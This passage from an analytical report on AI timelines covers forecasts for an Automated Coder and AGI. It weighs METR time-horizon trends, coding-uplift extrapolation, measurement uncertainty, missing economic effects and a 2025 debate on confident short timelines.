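- Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
- Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

In the straight-line calculation, going from three hours in April 2026 to a three-year horizon takes 60 months at the old doubling time and 44 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens that by another six months. Most of the effect of the last two changes therefore came from the new measured estimate of the doubling time, and the rest from Kokotajlo's judgement about the required horizon. The calculation still ends in mid-2029, a year later than his median, but unlike the full model, it doesn't allow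 growth to accelerate.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this method had "huge weaknesses", because perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today, has to reach U, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

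d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, reaching the required uplift takes 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study published in February 2026 estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other two figures unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

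The growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the first number was the median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from that difference.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because he chose the inputs for all of them. The group tried to choose inputs without looking at the results first, but conceded that unconscious bias was possible. Commenters also objected that revenue can grow as more customers sign up, without any improvement in the AI.

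The table gives the August forecasts for the Automated Coder. The last column is the average daily chance of it arriving between the first two dates, if it hasn't already.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 1 in 520 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 1 in 1,600 |

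The three people who built the model disagree by 40 years about the date by which they are 90 percent sure the milestone will be reached. Lifland and Halstead both forecast later dates than the model does, mainly to allow for mistakes and obstacles that it leaves out. Lifland did the same with an earlier model, forecasting 2030 for a similar milestone that the model predicted for December 2028, and he now thinks his adjustment was right.

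The forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If a reader thinks there is a one in four chance that governments or companies delay the Automated Coder past 2029, Lifland's 50 percent by January 2030 falls to about 38 percent. The project's newer Q3.5 update, described in the previous section, makes a similar assumption.

### Why an Automated Coder is not AGI

A company could dismiss its programmers and still need people to choose what to build, judge which experiments were worth running and deal with customers. The AI Futures Project's milestone for AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on the August update gave Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone as November 2028, a year after his median for the Automated Coder.

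The gap between automating coding and reaching AGI is short only if automating coding soon leads to automating the rest. Halstead suggested that an AI's judgement and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill and delay even the coding milestone. If so, the same lag would probably delay AGI even more.

Another reader questioned whether a speed-up can predict autonomy. The reader argued that N times zero programmers is still zero, however large N is, so one needs evidence that AI can work without programmers. One of the forecasters replied that AI is taking over the work continuously, and that the speed-up shows how close it is to doing all of it. This seems right for work that people can hand over piece by piece. It is less convincing if a small, essential part resists automation, because the speed-up could then become very large while companies still needed people.

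### Clean tasks and messy work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any eight-hour job. Its human testers start each task with little background, like new employees, and take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks are mostly about software, and they have precise instructions and answers that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. AI does worse on METR's messier tasks, and its scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

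Forecasters can partly answer this objection by estimating how long AI would take to do equally well on messy work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with different horizon lengths. If the horizon for messy work is a hundredth of the measured one but grows as fast, it lags by 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months if each doubling takes four months. The delay would be much longer if AI improves more slowly at messy work. One reason to expect this is that companies train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when software can check them. Software can also check answers to METR's tasks, so the tasks may overrepresent the abilities that are easiest to train.

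The November assessment was an attempt to test this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the failures. The failures are good evidence of a gap but little help in predicting when it will close, because one cannot extrapolate from a single score of zero.

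The horizon can vary greatly with the choice of tasks and the success rate required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50 percent horizon would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that AI has already passed the one-year threshold, or the second to argue that it is still many doublings short.

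### How good are the measurements?

The longest tasks matter most for the forecast and have the weakest data. Of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Its 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably, so it had clearly improved whatever its exact horizon was.

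METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a statistical correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. An error of that size moves an extrapolated date by about five weeks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. This could distort the trend, because going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40 minutes, so part of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may be an illusion. But progress has stayed fast since then. The horizon grew 60-fold in 23 months, from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to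 a 40-hour working week in November 2026. That is a doubling every 3.9 months, though the newest figure comes from a different set of tasks.

### Could the trend end?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold per year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The fast growth coincided with a rapid increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning. A company can easily multiply that spending by ten when it is 1 percent of the budget, but not when it is half the budget.

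The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. If it starts in January 2027 and growth falls back to threefold per year, the 80 percent horizon reaches a working year in mid-2031, about two years later than in the main calculation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also expected computing and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved its date for the rapid takeoff in *AI 2027* about a year later. A forecaster using the horizon trend can arrive at a date several decades away only by assuming that the trend nearly stops or that it measures the wrong thing.

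METR can't rule out that the exponential trend will stop. An S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, looks exponential early on, so the data so far can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

### The missing economic effects

AI has had little effect on employment, although one would expect employers to need far fewer people if AI can complete a week of work. Part of the explanation is reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80 percent horizon rather than the 50 percent one to decide how much work to give an AI without review, and many jobs require much more than 80 percent reliability. Companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology.

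But slow adoption can't explain all of the delay. Software companies adopted AI eagerly, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding tool was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In the same month, METR published its finding that AI made developers only 4 to 20 percent faster. Even if that estimate was too low, it suggests that a 12-hour horizon was much less useful in practice than it sounds. The lack of economic effects is therefore some evidence that current AI still lacks abilities that people need at work, but weak evidence about how long AI will take to gain them.

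Epoch AI notes that this kind of doubt explains more of the gap between Lifland's timeline and the longer one of the start-up Mechanize than any disagreement about future test scores does.

### Do confident short timelines make sense?

In 2025, AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated the case for longer timelines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski put the chance of a general AI that rapidly improves itself at about 50 percent by 2029. Benson-Tilsen argued only that AGI wasn't extremely likely within ten years, not that it was far away. Their positions are closer than they look but still conflict. If Demski's estimate reflected a constant yearly chance, it would imply almost 80 percent within ten years.

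Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies the step from "AI keeps succeeding at new tasks" to "AI will soon succeed at truly novel ones". He thought a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and of which people have found few. As evidence, he pointed out that AI did badly on creative problems, needed far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, and couldn't do what a human with the same vast knowledge could do. He also thought language models mostly copy concepts from people, whereas children largely form the concept of a chair for themselves and then learn the word.

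Demski first extrapolated from earlier models. GPT-2 wrote like a middle school pupil, GPT-3 like a high school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted this and made a better argument, that companies had already changed their training methods twice and he expected more such changes. The first change was to train models on human judgements of their answers, which only requires people to recognise a good answer, not write one. The second was to train them on problems that software can check, which removes the human limit for those problems.

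An onlooker objected that each time Demski found a way around one weakness, he should have expected another that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that researchers can try again after every failure, and that AI can help with the remaining problems before it has every human ability. On the need for so many examples, he cited experiments in which models reached the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much text as a person encounters.

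The retries are a strong reason to expect the problems to be solved eventually, but they don't show that this will take four years rather than twenty. Later events have weakened part of Benson-Tilsen's case. In 2025 he and Demski both thought that AI performed poorly on novel problems, and Demski found that its attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a hidden basic error. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium problem. A defender of long timelines can still reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and the failures in METR's November tests support that reply.

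Demski also admitted that his median varied between a few years and decades depending on whom he had talked to last. Someone whose estimate moves that easily should combine the two views into one wide distribution instead of reporting whichever currently seems more convincing.

### Dates in late 2026

The leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6 percent chance. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. At a summit in India in 2026, he said "maybe within five years" and thought it needed one or two more breakthroughs. The earlier end of his range has hardly moved, from 2030 to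 2031.

Other forecasters besides Davidson have shortened their timelines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Others remain much more cautious. According to a reader's comment on the August update, the median date for AGI on Metaculus was February 2033 as of 4 September. The expert panel's median in the spring was 2050. These groups use different definitions, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. Much of it comes from disagreement over whether AI that can do software research will quickly learn to do everything else.

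Some people think AGI has already arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI, and the *Nature* article of February 2026 argued the same about the best systems of that time. Their case is strongest if the standard is a single capable person. Nobody is competent in as many fields as a current model, and most people, like the models, would fail to design a useful test for METR. If the standard is a capable person in each occupation, the models' failure at this task counts against AGI, because METR's own staff can do it.

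This report uses the second standard for AGI, because "virtually any cognitive task" includes tasks that only specialists can do. The systems of late 2026 fall short of it on work that depends on judgement, and probably on learning a job over months as an employee does. The first standard is also reasonable, but anyone who adopts it has to accept that AGI arrived without most of the consequences that people on the Extropians list expected. They would need a separate name and forecast for the AI that brings those consequences.
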